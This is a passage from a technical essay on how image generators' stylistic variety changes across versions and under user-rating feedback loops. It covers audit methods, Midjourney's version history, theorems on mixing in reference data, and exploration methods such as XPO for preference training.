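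The auditor should therefore add measures that respond less to the subject, such as the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast, which DivGenBench uses, or the distance between images in an encoder that represents style. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, uses one such encoder, CSD, to check whether images match a requested style. Comparing related subjects also helps. *CuRe* (2025), which tests how generators depict cultural artifacts, measures variety among images of one artifact separately from variety across its category. An auditor could likewise measure variety within one breed of dog separately from variety across dogs in general.

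To measure how far a style has moved, the auditor can compare old and new images made from the same prompt:

shift = average distance between old and new images − (average distance within the old set + average distance within the new set) / 2

If images are 0.57 apart within each version and 0.80 apart between versions, the style has shifted by 0.23, but variety within the prompt is unchanged. If images are also 0.57 apart between versions, this measure detects no shift. It can't identify what changed, but *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents CompCon, a method that searches for visual attributes, such as wet streets, that two generators depict differently.

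### When unrelated prompts return the same picture

A generator that returns nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts shows an extreme loss of variety. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied these "default images" in Midjourney in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They think the generator falls back on familiar patterns when it doesn't recognize the words.

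They began with 130 prompts that were likely to confuse it, including rare names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They sorted the 520 images by eye and found ten recurring pictures, such as a woman with a bird on her head. All these runs used the same seed, the number that sets the random noise from which an image starts. With other seeds, the same prompt produced different default images that shared only some motifs, so part of the resemblance seems to have come from the shared noise.

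To check whether this happens in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 189,432 prompts of up to 25 characters from four of Midjourney's Discord channels. The prompts dated from July 2022 to March 2025 and had produced 757,728 images, from version 1 to version 6.1. The analysis had four steps:

1. They converted each image to numbers with CLIP and grouped images with a cosine distance of up to 0.1, keeping groups of at least three.
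2. They merged groups whose centers were very similar.
3. They discarded a group if any word appeared in half or more of its prompts.
4. They also discarded groups whose prompts had similar meanings, so that pictures from "dog" and "labrador" would not count.

This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, or about 4.8% of the total. The median group had five images and the largest had 100. None of the ten pictures from the manual experiment appeared, presumably because users' seeds were mostly random.

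Simonen and colleagues point out that the 4.8% is not an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney, because it covers only very short prompts and depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting the results. It also doesn't show a trend, because they don't give a rate for each version. They describe the default images of early versions as simpler and more abstract and those of later versions as more intricate, and they expect default images to become rarer as generators learn more words. A fair comparison between versions would need equal samples, because similar images are easier to find in a larger collection, and theirs had 173,468 images from version 3 but only 51,712 from version 6.1.

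In a separate online study, 48 people rated from 1 to 7 how satisfied they were with four images, each shown with a prompt. An image that matched its prompt averaged 4.6, and a full default image averaged 2.4. Simonen and colleagues had generated the other two after secretly replacing part of the prompt with a nonsense word. The image missing some leaves and flowers averaged 2.6, but the one missing a raven averaged 4.9, slightly higher than the correct image. With only one picture per condition, the scores may partly reflect how attractive each picture was. Still, user ratings are not a reliable way to detect that a generator has ignored part of a request.

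### An audit procedure

An outside auditor can test a commercial generator without access to its training data.

1. **Fix the prompts before making any images.** A list of 200 could contain 100 short prompts that leave the style open and 100 long ones that describe the desired picture in detail. Images that users have posted are a poor substitute, because their prompts change. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that prompts in Civiverse, a large dataset, became more formulaic over time, perhaps partly because a new family of generators worked best with standard tags.

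2. **Run every version that is still available.** On Midjourney, users can select an older version with the --v parameter. The auditor should also save the images, because versions disappear. V8.0 Alpha became unavailable on July 24, 2026, about four months after its release, according to the guide *AI Image Generation*.

3. **Make at least eight images per prompt, each with a different seed.** Using one seed for every prompt could create the kind of resemblance that Simonen and colleagues found. They also suspect that Midjourney has an internal mechanism for making the four images in a grid differ, so it is safer to take one image from each of eight grids. More images give steadier results, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) used 40 for each of 40 prompts.

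4. **Use both the default style and a reduced style.** On Midjourney, the reduced style could be Raw mode with the stylize parameter at 0. Personalization should be off. The chaos parameter, which Midjourney offers for adding variety, should stay at the same value throughout. All images should have the same shape and resolution.

5. **Set aside malformed and off-prompt images.** The auditor should report the results with and without them, using the same number of images from each version, because the highest possible Vendi score rises with the number of images.

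6. **Compare the versions prompt by prompt.** The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of prompts, since images from one prompt aren't independent evidence about other prompts. If the change in average distance varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.007, and the auditor could usually detect an average change of 0.02.

If variety falls in the default style but not in raw mode, which applies less of that style, users can still get the older range by changing a setting. If it falls in both, the loss is probably in the underlying generator. Raw mode may also change between versions, so it isn't a fixed standard.

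People should check the measurements, but asking them which set is "more diverse" works poorly. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, tested this with image sets whose correct ranking they knew. For sets of eight, people matched that ranking 27% of the time when they weren't told which attribute to judge, 53% when they were given one, such as the material of a chair, and 78% when they were also asked to count the different kinds in each set before comparing. For a house style, an auditor could ask how many different palettes or rendering styles appear in each set.

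The same experiments show the risk of relying on one automatic score. With the best image representation, the Vendi score agreed with human judgments about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the two generators were more clearly different. A small change in the Vendi score between neighboring versions may therefore have little to do with the variety people see.

### What measurements of successive generators show

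In an early attempt to follow variety across versions, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo with thousands of captions from a standard image collection. They made ten images per caption to measure variety within a prompt. Version 1.5 was the most varied within a prompt, and 2.1 was the most varied across prompts. XL followed prompts best but was less varied.

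In tests by Astolfi and colleagues, raising the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, usually improved prompt following but reduced variety in the same generator. Keeping only the images that matched the prompt best had a similar but weaker effect. They therefore ran each generator at many settings and plotted the Pareto front, the results that no other result beats on one goal without losing on another. Without this step, an auditor could conclude that a generator had narrowed when only its default guidance scale had risen.

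Later measurements mostly show the same decline in Stable Diffusion. *OneIG-Bench* used the average DreamSim distance within a prompt:

| Generator | Prompt following | Variety, all prompts | Variety, under 30 words | Variety, over 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.565 | 0.429 | 0.481 | 0.403 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.688 | 0.296 | 0.337 | 0.278 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.809 | 0.225 | 0.267 | 0.206 |
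| Imagen 3 | 0.843 | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.153 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.857 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.149 |
| Kolors 2.0 | 0.820 | 0.300 | 0.359 | 0.259 |

Variety fell by almost half from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.5 Large. Some of that loss was welcome, since version 1.5's variety came largely from images that didn't follow the prompt. Google's Imagen 4, by contrast, was slightly more varied than Imagen 3 overall and 12% more varied on short prompts, and it followed prompts a little better. Kolors 2.0, another commercial generator, followed prompts about as well as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but was a third more varied, so following prompts that well doesn't require so much uniformity.

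*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) also found that short prompts had a large effect. The study used thirteen open generators from 2022 to 2025 to make images of 200 kinds of object, then trained an image classifier on each generator's output and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was only the object's name, the classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was right 45.5% of the time, and the one trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, only 9.9%. A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0%. The decline was uneven. It also reflects unrealistic textures, so classifier accuracy isn't a pure measure of variety.

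Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore measured variety more directly by comparing the generated images with real ones. Images from many of the weaker generators covered only a small part of the real range. Detailed captions greatly improved coverage, especially for these generators, so an audit that uses only long prompts could miss most of a house style. The improvement doesn't prove that the generators had kept all of their variety, because hundreds of different captions add variety that one repeated word doesn't.

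*GeoDiv* (2026), which measures variety in how generators depict objects from different countries, also found less variety in newer generators, but the differences were modest. Its score for variety in the objects' appearance was 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.45 for 3 Medium and 0.40 for 3.5.

The human evaluation by Albuquerque and colleagues provides evidence against narrowing. They collected 24,591 judgments, including pilot runs, of images from five generators, covering 86 combinations of a subject and an attribute, such as apples and color. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 didn't significantly beat any competitor. The researchers see this as progress in diversity. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which makes Imagen, but the raters agreed closely with one another, so the result deserves weight.

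Both kinds of result can be right. A newer generator may show apples in more colors while giving every apple the same soft light and blurred background. Raters counting colors would report more variety, while a measure that compares whole images could show less. An auditor studying a house style should count features of the style itself, such as soft light and blurred backgrounds.

Text generators may be growing more alike too. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 language models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different providers gave increasingly similar answers, and the average distance between those answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study took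 one answer per prompt from each model, so it measured convergence between providers and not the variety of any one model's answers.

### Midjourney's descriptions of its versions

The public record on Midjourney consists mainly of the company's own descriptions. Midjourney's *Legacy Features* calls version 2, from 2022, "creative, colorful, and painterly with low coherency". In 2023, Midjourney said V5 had "more diverse outputs" and a "wider stylistic range" along with higher quality.

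V5.1 then moved back toward a stronger default look. *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023) quotes the company as calling it "more opinionated (like V4)" and much easier to use with short prompts. An opinionated generator fills in what a short prompt leaves open, which helps beginners but also makes a house style more visible. Midjourney added a RAW mode for experts who wanted less of this "opinionatedness". V5.2 added "higher variation modes".

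Holz described version 7, released in April 2025, as a "totally different architecture", according to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7*. It was also the first version to have personalization on by default, and users had to rate about 200 images to set up a profile. People using the default settings no longer shared one style, so an audit of version 7 needs to turn personalization off to be comparable with earlier versions.

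V8 Alpha, released in March 2026, was another "entirely new model". Midjourney said it was still working on the default aesthetics and recommended Raw mode for photographs or a plainer look. It later told users that aesthetics "remain consistent" between V7 and V8.1. If that is accurate, the company kept its style through a major change of model, which probably took deliberate effort. V8.2, released in July 2026, was supposed to be "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh", and to produce far fewer low-quality images. Having fewer low-quality images would lower many measures of variety even if the good images became more varied.

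These descriptions alternate between a wider range and a stronger default look, and then between continuity and freshness, so they don't show a steady narrowing. But they come from marketing announcements rather than measurements. "More diverse" might also refer to the range of styles users can request, which could widen while the default narrows.

Independent tests of new versions have usually been too small to show whether the house style narrowed. Willison compared Midjourney V5 and V5.1 with one prompt, "pelicans having a tea party". The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation* tried V8 on a complicated scene in which a horse rides an astronaut. V8 failed, but the test measured prompt following, not variety.

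### Separating the effect of ratings from other changes

Even a careful audit that found narrowing wouldn't show that ratings had caused it, because new training data alone can change a style. In the CompCon experiments, PixArt Alpha and Playground 2.5 differed from other generators in similar ways, although they don't share a base model. The researchers suspect the similarity arose because both developers focused on highly aesthetic training images.

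| Change between versions | How it could affect variety |
|---|---|
| New architecture | The generator may follow prompts more closely and leave less to chance |
| New training data | Images chosen for their beauty may already share a style |
| Prompt rewriting | Hidden additions to short prompts may add variety, or add the same phrases every time |
| Faster generation | Training a generator to work in fewer steps can reduce variety, as Astolfi and colleagues suspect happened with Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo |
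| Default settings | Guidance, filtering or personalization may change while the underlying generator stays the same |
| Art direction | The company may choose a narrower or bolder look on purpose |

Midjourney's versions changed in several of these ways at once. To isolate the effect of ratings, a developer would have to start from one saved generator and train three copies with the same prompts, number of ratings, training steps and penalty. Only the ratings would differ:

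| Copy | Ratings used in each round |
|---|---|
| Fresh ratings | People's choices among the copy's own latest outputs |
| Scrambled ratings | Pairs of the copy's own latest outputs, with the preferred image in each pair assigned at random |
| Original-pool ratings | People's new choices among outputs of the saved generator |

After each round, the developer would audit all three copies. The copy with scrambled ratings is a control, like the loop with random picks described earlier. If the copy with fresh ratings narrowed more than the one with original-pool ratings, rating the latest outputs would have added narrowing beyond that from ordinary preference training. The developer should repeat the experiment a few times with different random seeds, since results can vary between runs.

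Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a commercial generator. The nearest experiments hold the starting generator fixed but cover only one round. *DiverseGRPO* (2025), for example, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on scores from PickScore or HPSv3 and found that the standard method produced repetitive faces, poses and font colors. Ferbach and colleagues and Wei and colleagues ran many rounds, but with simulated users and mostly tiny images.

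At each release, a company could test whether training on the latest ratings narrowed the model's style by training a second copy without them and comparing the variety of the two copies' outputs. Both copies would have the same architecture, settings and other data, so any difference in variety would come from the latest ratings or the additional training on them. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they see only the released version.

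## Adding outside material to each training round

A developer who finds that ratings are narrowing the generator can train the next version on something besides users' picks. Reference data is training material that doesn't depend on the current model, such as human work or a fixed early model's outputs. Suppose that picks make up a share c of the training data, that reference data makes up the rest, and that the new generator reproduces the mix perfectly. The curation formula then becomes

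new share of x = (1 − c) × reference share of x + c × old share of x × H(x)

The reference data stays the same in every round. In the three-style example, style C starts at 25% of the output, and raters like it slightly less than the others. Without reference data, its share falls toward zero. If half of every training set is reference data in the original proportions, its share can't fall below 12.5%, whatever raters pick.

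Wei and colleagues derived a formula for where such a loop ends up if tastes are fixed and users choose from very many candidates. For the three styles, it gives these end states:

| Picks as a share of training data | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 63.3% | 24.6% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 20.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 34.6% | 23.7% |

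Even 10% reference data makes a large difference. Reference data can also bring a style back. After ten rounds of training on picks alone, style C is down to 1%, and one more round with half reference data raises it to about 13%. But the developer has to include reference data in every later round, because selection resumes without it.

### What the mixing theorems guarantee

Ferbach and colleagues proved two results for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. Write q for the ratio of picks to reference data, so that q is 1 when the mix is half and half, and write s for exp(r) as before. After any number of rounds,

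average of s ≥ reference average of s + q/(1 + q)³ × (K − 1)/K × (variance of s in the reference data / highest s)

Users' choices therefore still improve the generator, by the users' own standard, as long as they like some reference outputs better than others. The guaranteed improvement is small, however. The factor q/(1 + q)³ peaks at 0.148, when picks make up a third of the data, so the guarantee is at most 15% of the one for a single round on picks alone. The guarantee shrinks as the share of picks rises above a third, but that decline comes from the method of proof and isn't a reason to stop there. In the table, more picks always mean more of the best-liked style.

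The companion result limits how far the generator can drift. Selection from K candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If no output currently exceeds M times its reference probability, then after the next round none can exceed (1 + qKM)/(1 + q) times it. Setting this equal to M gives a ceiling that the loop never passes:

M = 1 / (1 − q(K − 1))

The KL divergence from the reference is then at most log M. The formula requires q to be below 1/(K − 1), so picks must make up less than 1/K of the mix. The limit is 50% when users choose between pairs, 25% with a grid of four and 10% with ten candidates. With a grid of four and q at 0.2, picks make up 17% of the mix, M is 2.5, and the divergence is at most ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

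This ceiling matters for rare styles but adds little for common ones. Style A starts at 40%, so its ceiling is 2.5 times that, or 100%, and the mixing formula already keeps it at or below 50%. Under this mix, the well-liked fourth style from the earlier example, which started at one output in a million, would never exceed 2.5 in a million. Reference data protects the styles it contains, but it also limits the growth of a popular new style unless the developer adds that style to the reference data.

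Ferbach and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment, in which simulated users preferred pictures that a classifier was confident about, with a training set that was one-third generated images the users had picked and two-thirds real photographs in each round. The ten classes stayed roughly equally common, and the average reward rose and then leveled off. The theorem's ceiling applies to this mix only when users choose between pairs. The experiment kept one image in 20, so the theorem probably didn't cover it, but the loop was still stable.

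### When tastes change too

The floor and the ceiling hold even if users' tastes change every round, because neither depends on the rewards. They don't determine where the loop ends up between those limits. For Wei and colleagues' proof that the loop reaches a single equilibrium from any start, the mix has to satisfy

c × (2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) + 4τ × e^(4τ)) < 1

where τ, the sharpness of choice, multiplies the rewards before users choose.

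The condition is far too strict to use. In the main experiments τ was 5, which limits picks to about one in ten billion training images. Each training set had 5,000 images, so a single pick would have violated the condition. With τ at 1, the limit is 0.28%. Even if users chose at random, the limit would be only 17%.

The theorem is conservative. In the earlier example, two styles are equally liked and tastes follow the output, which corresponds to τ = 1. If the reference data contains equal amounts of both styles, the loop always ends in an even split as long as reference data makes up at least a third of the mix. With only a fifth, whichever style starts ahead ends up with about 81% of the output. Raising τ to 5 increases the necessary share of reference data to about 71%, which still leaves 29% for picks, while the theorem allows almost none.

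The experiments with reference data therefore have to be judged on their own. Wei and colleagues ran the loop for 20 rounds with 90% real photographs, once with users who preferred airplanes and once with users who preferred cats. The class shares stayed close to even in both runs. This is weaker evidence for a single equilibrium than it looks, because the mixing formula keeps every class between 9% and 19% whatever users want. Users' tastes also changed so slowly that the two groups must still have disagreed at the end.

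A stable loop can still overproduce one category. When reference data made up half of the training data, airplanes settled at around 50% of the output, five times their share of the photographs.

### Finding the cheapest mix

Some kinds of reference data cost more than others. Wei and colleagues propose a method for choosing among them. The platform lists the features it wants to preserve, sets a minimum share for each and estimates the cost of one example of each kind. For each possible share of picks, a linear program (a standard method for minimizing a cost under constraints) finds the cheapest reference mix that guarantees the minimums. The platform then chooses the cheapest of these mixes.

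When the protected kinds are clearly distinct, the constraint is simple:

reference share of a protected kind ≥ minimum share / (1 − c)

The test protected four CIFAR-10 classes, each with a minimum of 8%, while the simulated users preferred airplanes. The invented costs were 25 to 30 units for a frog, horse, ship or truck, 1 for an airplane or automobile, and 11 to 16 for the other classes.

| Reference mix | Picks as a share of training data | Cost per round | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
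|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| All classes equally | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The cheaper uniform mix missed the minimum for all four classes, while the designed mix met it at two thirds of the cost of the more expensive uniform mix. The designed mix can be calculated by hand. To guarantee each protected class 8% of a 5,000-image training set, the platform needs 400 images of each class every round, which cost 44,000 in total. The rest of the reference data is filler, so the method raises the share of picks until almost no filler remains.

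The real reduction is probably smaller than a third. A uniform mix made up of about one-third picks would have used around 55,000 and, judging by the two uniform runs, might just have met the minimum. Each row also reports only a single run.

The guarantee of these minimums needs much weaker assumptions than the guarantee of a single equilibrium. Wei and colleagues state the minimums for the equilibrium, under the same impractical condition, but the mixing formula gives the same minimums after every round with no condition on τ, as long as the generator copies its training data faithfully.

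The designed mix has one serious drawback for creative work. Each protected class makes up about 24% of the mix, and automobiles make up 2.6%. It contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing stops selection from removing those four classes. A platform that used this method for styles would have to name every style it wanted to keep, and it would probably overlook styles that have no name.

### When the outside material comes from other generators

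Some material that looks independent comes from other companies' rating loops. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators side by side on CIFAR-10. One generator's simulated users preferred warm colors, and the other's preferred cool colors. Each generator trained on half real photographs and half images picked by simulated users, including some from the other generator. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 extra picks per round, which raised picks from 50% to 60% of its data.

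The extra picks brought its images closer to its own users' taste when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator. Above that share, they moved the images further away, because many of the added images reflected the opposite taste. A company in this position could therefore please its users less by collecting more ratings and following them faithfully.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that interaction between models can reverse the effect of picks, even those that point in the right direction. Their worked example, with a captioning model and an image model, is unconvincing because retraining would move the models away from the stable point they analyze. With the numbers they chose, each full exchange between the models multiplies part of any deviation from that point by about −1.6. The experiment with warm and cool colors is better evidence. They also prove that a pair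 of interacting models has a single stable point when there is enough real data, and that above this threshold, the effect of synthetic data on how well the models match users' preferences grows at most in proportion to its share.

Exchanging outputs also makes generators more alike. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, modeled a network of generators that each train on their own real data and on one another's outputs. If the exchange is symmetric and the generators copy their training data faithfully, then

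variance between generators ≤ variance between their real datasets / (1 + λμ)²

where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data and μ measures how well connected the network is. Suppose that half of each company's data is synthetic and that it comes equally from every company, including itself. Then μ is 1, and the variance between the generators is at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. In tests with four generators trained on different CIFAR-10 classes, more synthetic data and denser connections generally made the generators more similar.

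This measures differences between generators, not the variety within any one of them, and the model does not include user choices. A generator with a narrow house style might even become more varied by learning from its competitors. People who use several services would see less variety, because the services would all look the same.

Images scraped from the web can cause all of these effects. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a very large web dataset used to train image generators, already contained generated images. If a fifth of a company's reference data is actually recent picks from its own generator, a planned half-and-half mix becomes 60% picks and 40% genuine reference data. The guaranteed minimum for style C then drops from 12.5% to 10%.

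### Material a platform could use

The cheapest source is probably a saved copy of an early generator. Both mixing theorems allow this, and the company can produce as many images as it needs for the prompts that users currently write. Some of these images would have mangled hands or fail to match their prompts, so people should remove the defective ones first. They should not use an aesthetic score to do this, because it would repeat the selection that the reference data is meant to counteract.

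A saved generator can preserve only what it could already make. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model retrained without selection on a fixed mix of all its predecessors' outputs stops changing, so it can't move back toward the original human work. To add a style the first generator lacked, such as the pencil sketch from the dog example, the company needs human material. Licensed archives from before image generators became common are the safest choice, because they can't contain other generators' house styles. Commissioned work costs more per image but can fill particular gaps.

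The captions on reference images matter as much as the images themselves. A plain photograph captioned "plain documentary photograph of a dog" teaches the generator to follow a detailed request, but it may do little to change what the generator produces for the prompt "dog". At least some of the reference images should therefore have short, open-ended captions like the prompts users write.

The theorems also assume that the developer trains directly on picks. A developer who uses a reward model instead could alternate reward training with training the generator to imitate the reference data, or penalize the generator for drifting from a fixed reference generator. Both methods should help, but the guarantees above don't cover them.

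### The cost in user approval

Reference data keeps some outputs that users like less, so a generator trained with it will lose some comparisons. If raters' preferences are mild, this disadvantage is small. In the three-style example, suppose that one generator makes only style A and another has reached the end state of training with half reference data. Raters would choose the first generator's image 53.6% of the time. A company would need a fairly large test to notice the difference, and the second generator would still make style B 33% of the time and style C 20% of the time.

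The loss is much larger when preferences are strong. If users like airplanes as much as the users in the CIFAR-10 experiments did, the formula predicts that they would choose an all-airplane generator over one trained with half reference data about 72% of the time. Preferences between styles are probably much weaker, but the preference for well-drawn hands over badly drawn ones may not be. This is another reason to remove defects from the reference data.

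Experiments with simulated users don't show what real customers would give up. A company could find out by training two copies of a generator, one with reference data and one without, and giving each to a random group of users. The test should last at least a month, since the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that users' first choices may exaggerate how much they lose by getting more variety.

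## Showing raters more than the current model's usual output

Reference data changes what the next generator trains on. A developer can also change what raters see through exploration, which means showing them outputs that the current model would rarely produce.

The easiest way to explore is to sample more randomly. Language models have a temperature setting for this, and a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If temperature acted directly on style shares, this setting would change the three-style generator's shares after ten rounds from 88.5%, 10.5% and 1% to 69%, 24% and 7%. In practice, temperature acts on each word or word fragment, and raising it also produces more errors. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that quality dropped sharply when the temperature was raised for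 a model that was inventing characters.

A developer can also mix in outputs from older or rival models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew candidate answers from 30 open language models. Rival models can show raters styles that the current generator never produces, even with extra randomness.

Older models can make the comparisons too easy, though. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model for three rounds. The average reward reached 0.21 when both answers in each pair came from the current model, but only −2.63 when one came from the previous version and the other from the original model.

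The remaining methods need an estimate of what the ratings so far leave uncertain. The developer can add a bonus that makes the generator produce more of the uncertain outputs, or leave the generator unchanged and ask raters to compare the pairs of outputs whose results are hardest to predict.

### What a tenth of the ratings buys

Suppose a developer collects ratings on 10,000 pairs of images per round and reserves 10% of the pairs for exploration, drawing both images evenly from 50 styles. These 1,000 pairs contain 2,000 images, about 40 per style, regardless of how often the model currently produces each style. Without exploration, a style that makes up 0.1% of the model's output would appear about 20 times per round, and a style that makes up one in a million images would appear about once in 50 rounds.

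Forty appearances are enough to detect a strong preference but not a mild one. If raters choose a style 40% of the time, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points after one round. After five rounds it is 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 40% from an even split. Random pairing also gives almost no information about what makes one image better than another in the same style, because it produces an average of only 0.4 same-style pairs per style per round. Pairing every image with another in its own style would produce 20, but those pairs would not compare one style with another.

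The developer has to list the 50 styles and get the generator to produce work in each one. The developer can often do this by adding the style's name to the prompt and hiding the addition from raters.

### One user's 5,445 ratings

Gwern made the 5,445 Midjourney ratings mentioned earlier in about a week in 2024 to train a personal profile. He thought the ratings after the first 400 or so had achieved very little. Most of the images looked alike, with many interiors, food and glossy marketing pictures. Some were malformed, and the same ones kept coming back.

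The two images in a pair often had nothing in common. If a user prefers a de Stijl painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the choice doesn't show whether the user disliked the swimsuit, the model or photography in general. Gwern recommends pairing images that have no defects and are as similar as possible except in their aesthetics, using styles the user hasn't compared yet.

Gwern also argues that after so many ratings, a preference model should have been able to predict more than 95% of the choices. The information in a choice with probability p is

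−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Comparing two outputs gives 1 bit of information if raters are equally likely to prefer either one, but less than 0.29 bits if they would split 95:5. One evenly matched pair therefore gives more information than three lopsided ones.

This calculation gives only an upper limit on what the model can learn from a rating. Suppose a model predicts 50% for each of two pairs of images. In the first pair, the images are nearly identical and the user chooses at random, so the choice provides no information about their taste. In the second, the user would choose one style 95% of the time, but the model gives each style an equal chance of being the preferred one. That choice provides 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits about the user's taste. As a generator's output narrows, more of its pairs are nearly identical, and a rule that selects pairs only because their predictions are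 near 50% would waste ratings on them.

Gwern guesses that 50 well-chosen comparisons might work better than the 1,500 or more already made, but nobody has tested this. Another user replied that most of the roughly 2,000 images they had ranked were poor, yet their profile captured some of their key tastes. Gwern's summary, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, still recommends the feature. For version 8.2, Midjourney introduced a "much larger and improved pool of images" for creating profiles. That should reduce the repetition, but the announcement doesn't explain how the company pairs the images.

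### Whether chosen pairs beat random ones

Experiments with language models give mixed results. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) used D-optimal design, a standard statistical method, to choose the batch of pairs expected to give the most precise estimates of the reward model's parameters. This method consistently needed fewer annotations than the alternatives. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that an earlier selection rule worked well on one language model but did worse than random selection on another.

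*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selecting pairs instead of using random ones, although selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit of selection was stability. On one task, a small model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general ability tests, with huge differences between runs, while the same model trained on selected pairs lost nothing. The study tested only one selection rule, which favored prompts with unpredictable answers and then picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. That is close to the opposite of Gwern's proposal to ask about evenly matched pairs, so the result is little evidence for or against it.

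Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule closer to that proposal, which picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. Two new rules designed to pick pairs with large differences in quality did better, and the data they produced matched or beat older datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. But the 30 models differed greatly in size, and a language model did the rating. In a rating loop where most images come from one polished generator, the largest differences may be mainly between defective images and sound ones. Raters would then learn to reject defects, which is useful, but the developer would learn little about neglected styles.

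Image researchers have begun to use similar methods. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) chooses questions by how much their answers should reveal about the visual features a user wants. It does this to help that user get a better picture, not to choose ratings for training the next generator.

### How exploratory preference optimization works

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a loop without deliberate exploration can fail for a very long time. Their example has two possible responses, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. With the penalty β at 0.01, repeated DPO on the current model's outputs may never produce the better response in about 134,000 ratings, so it can remain well short of the best result for that long.

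Their algorithm, XPO, changes DPO only slightly:

1. Start with an existing model and keep a fixed copy of it as the reference model.
2. For a new prompt, get one response from the current model and one from the reference model.
3. Ask a rater which is better, and add the answer to all the earlier ratings.
4. Train the next model to minimize this sum:

   DPO loss on all ratings + α × sum of log(probability of each reference response)

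5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then use validation data to choose the best of the resulting models.

The DPO loss falls when the model gives preferred responses more probability, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones. The other term is the exploration bonus, with strength α. Minimizing it lowers the probability of responses that the reference model has already given, so other responses become more likely. The next ratings show whether these are improvements. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

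XPO's guarantee depends on a condition called coverability. There must be some mix of outputs in which no output is much rarer than it would be from any candidate model. Suppose there are four candidate generators, and each makes only one of four styles. In an even mix, each style has a share of 25%, so no candidate makes any output more than 4 times as often as the mix does, and the coverability coefficient is 4. If the starting generator makes one of the styles only once in a million outputs, the candidate that always makes that style does so a million times as often. Guarantees for methods without deliberate exploration depend on this larger ratio, whereas XPO's depends on the coverability coefficient. The developer doesn't need to know the ideal mix.

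XPO maximizes the usual KL-penalized reward. After T ratings, its shortfall from the best possible value is, with high probability, at most roughly proportional to

e^(2R) × √(C × log(number of candidate models) / T)

where R is the range of the rewards and C is the coverability coefficient. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many ratings. The first factor is 7.4 when R is 1 but about 22,000 when R is 5, as it was in the airplane experiment. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presented the first algorithm whose guarantee avoids this exponential factor.

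Xie and colleagues say XPO can explore beyond what the starting model supports, but their theorem assumes a limit on how much more probable any candidate model can make an output than the starting model does. XPO can therefore find a style that the starting model produces one time in a million, but not one to which it gives zero probability, such as the pencil sketch.

### Later versions, and the case against a bonus

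Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind several exploration bonuses. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus in its original theoretical form has no effect on the trained model. With some other penalties, it favors responses that the reference model already gives often. The simplified bonus that XPO uses does encourage exploration, and Li and colleagues' method generalizes it.

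Zhang and colleagues' method, DEPO, also accounts for what raters have already compared. It describes each pair by the differences between its two responses and gives a larger bonus when few earlier pairs differed in the same way. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes one response from the current model and chooses the other by how uncertain their comparison is.

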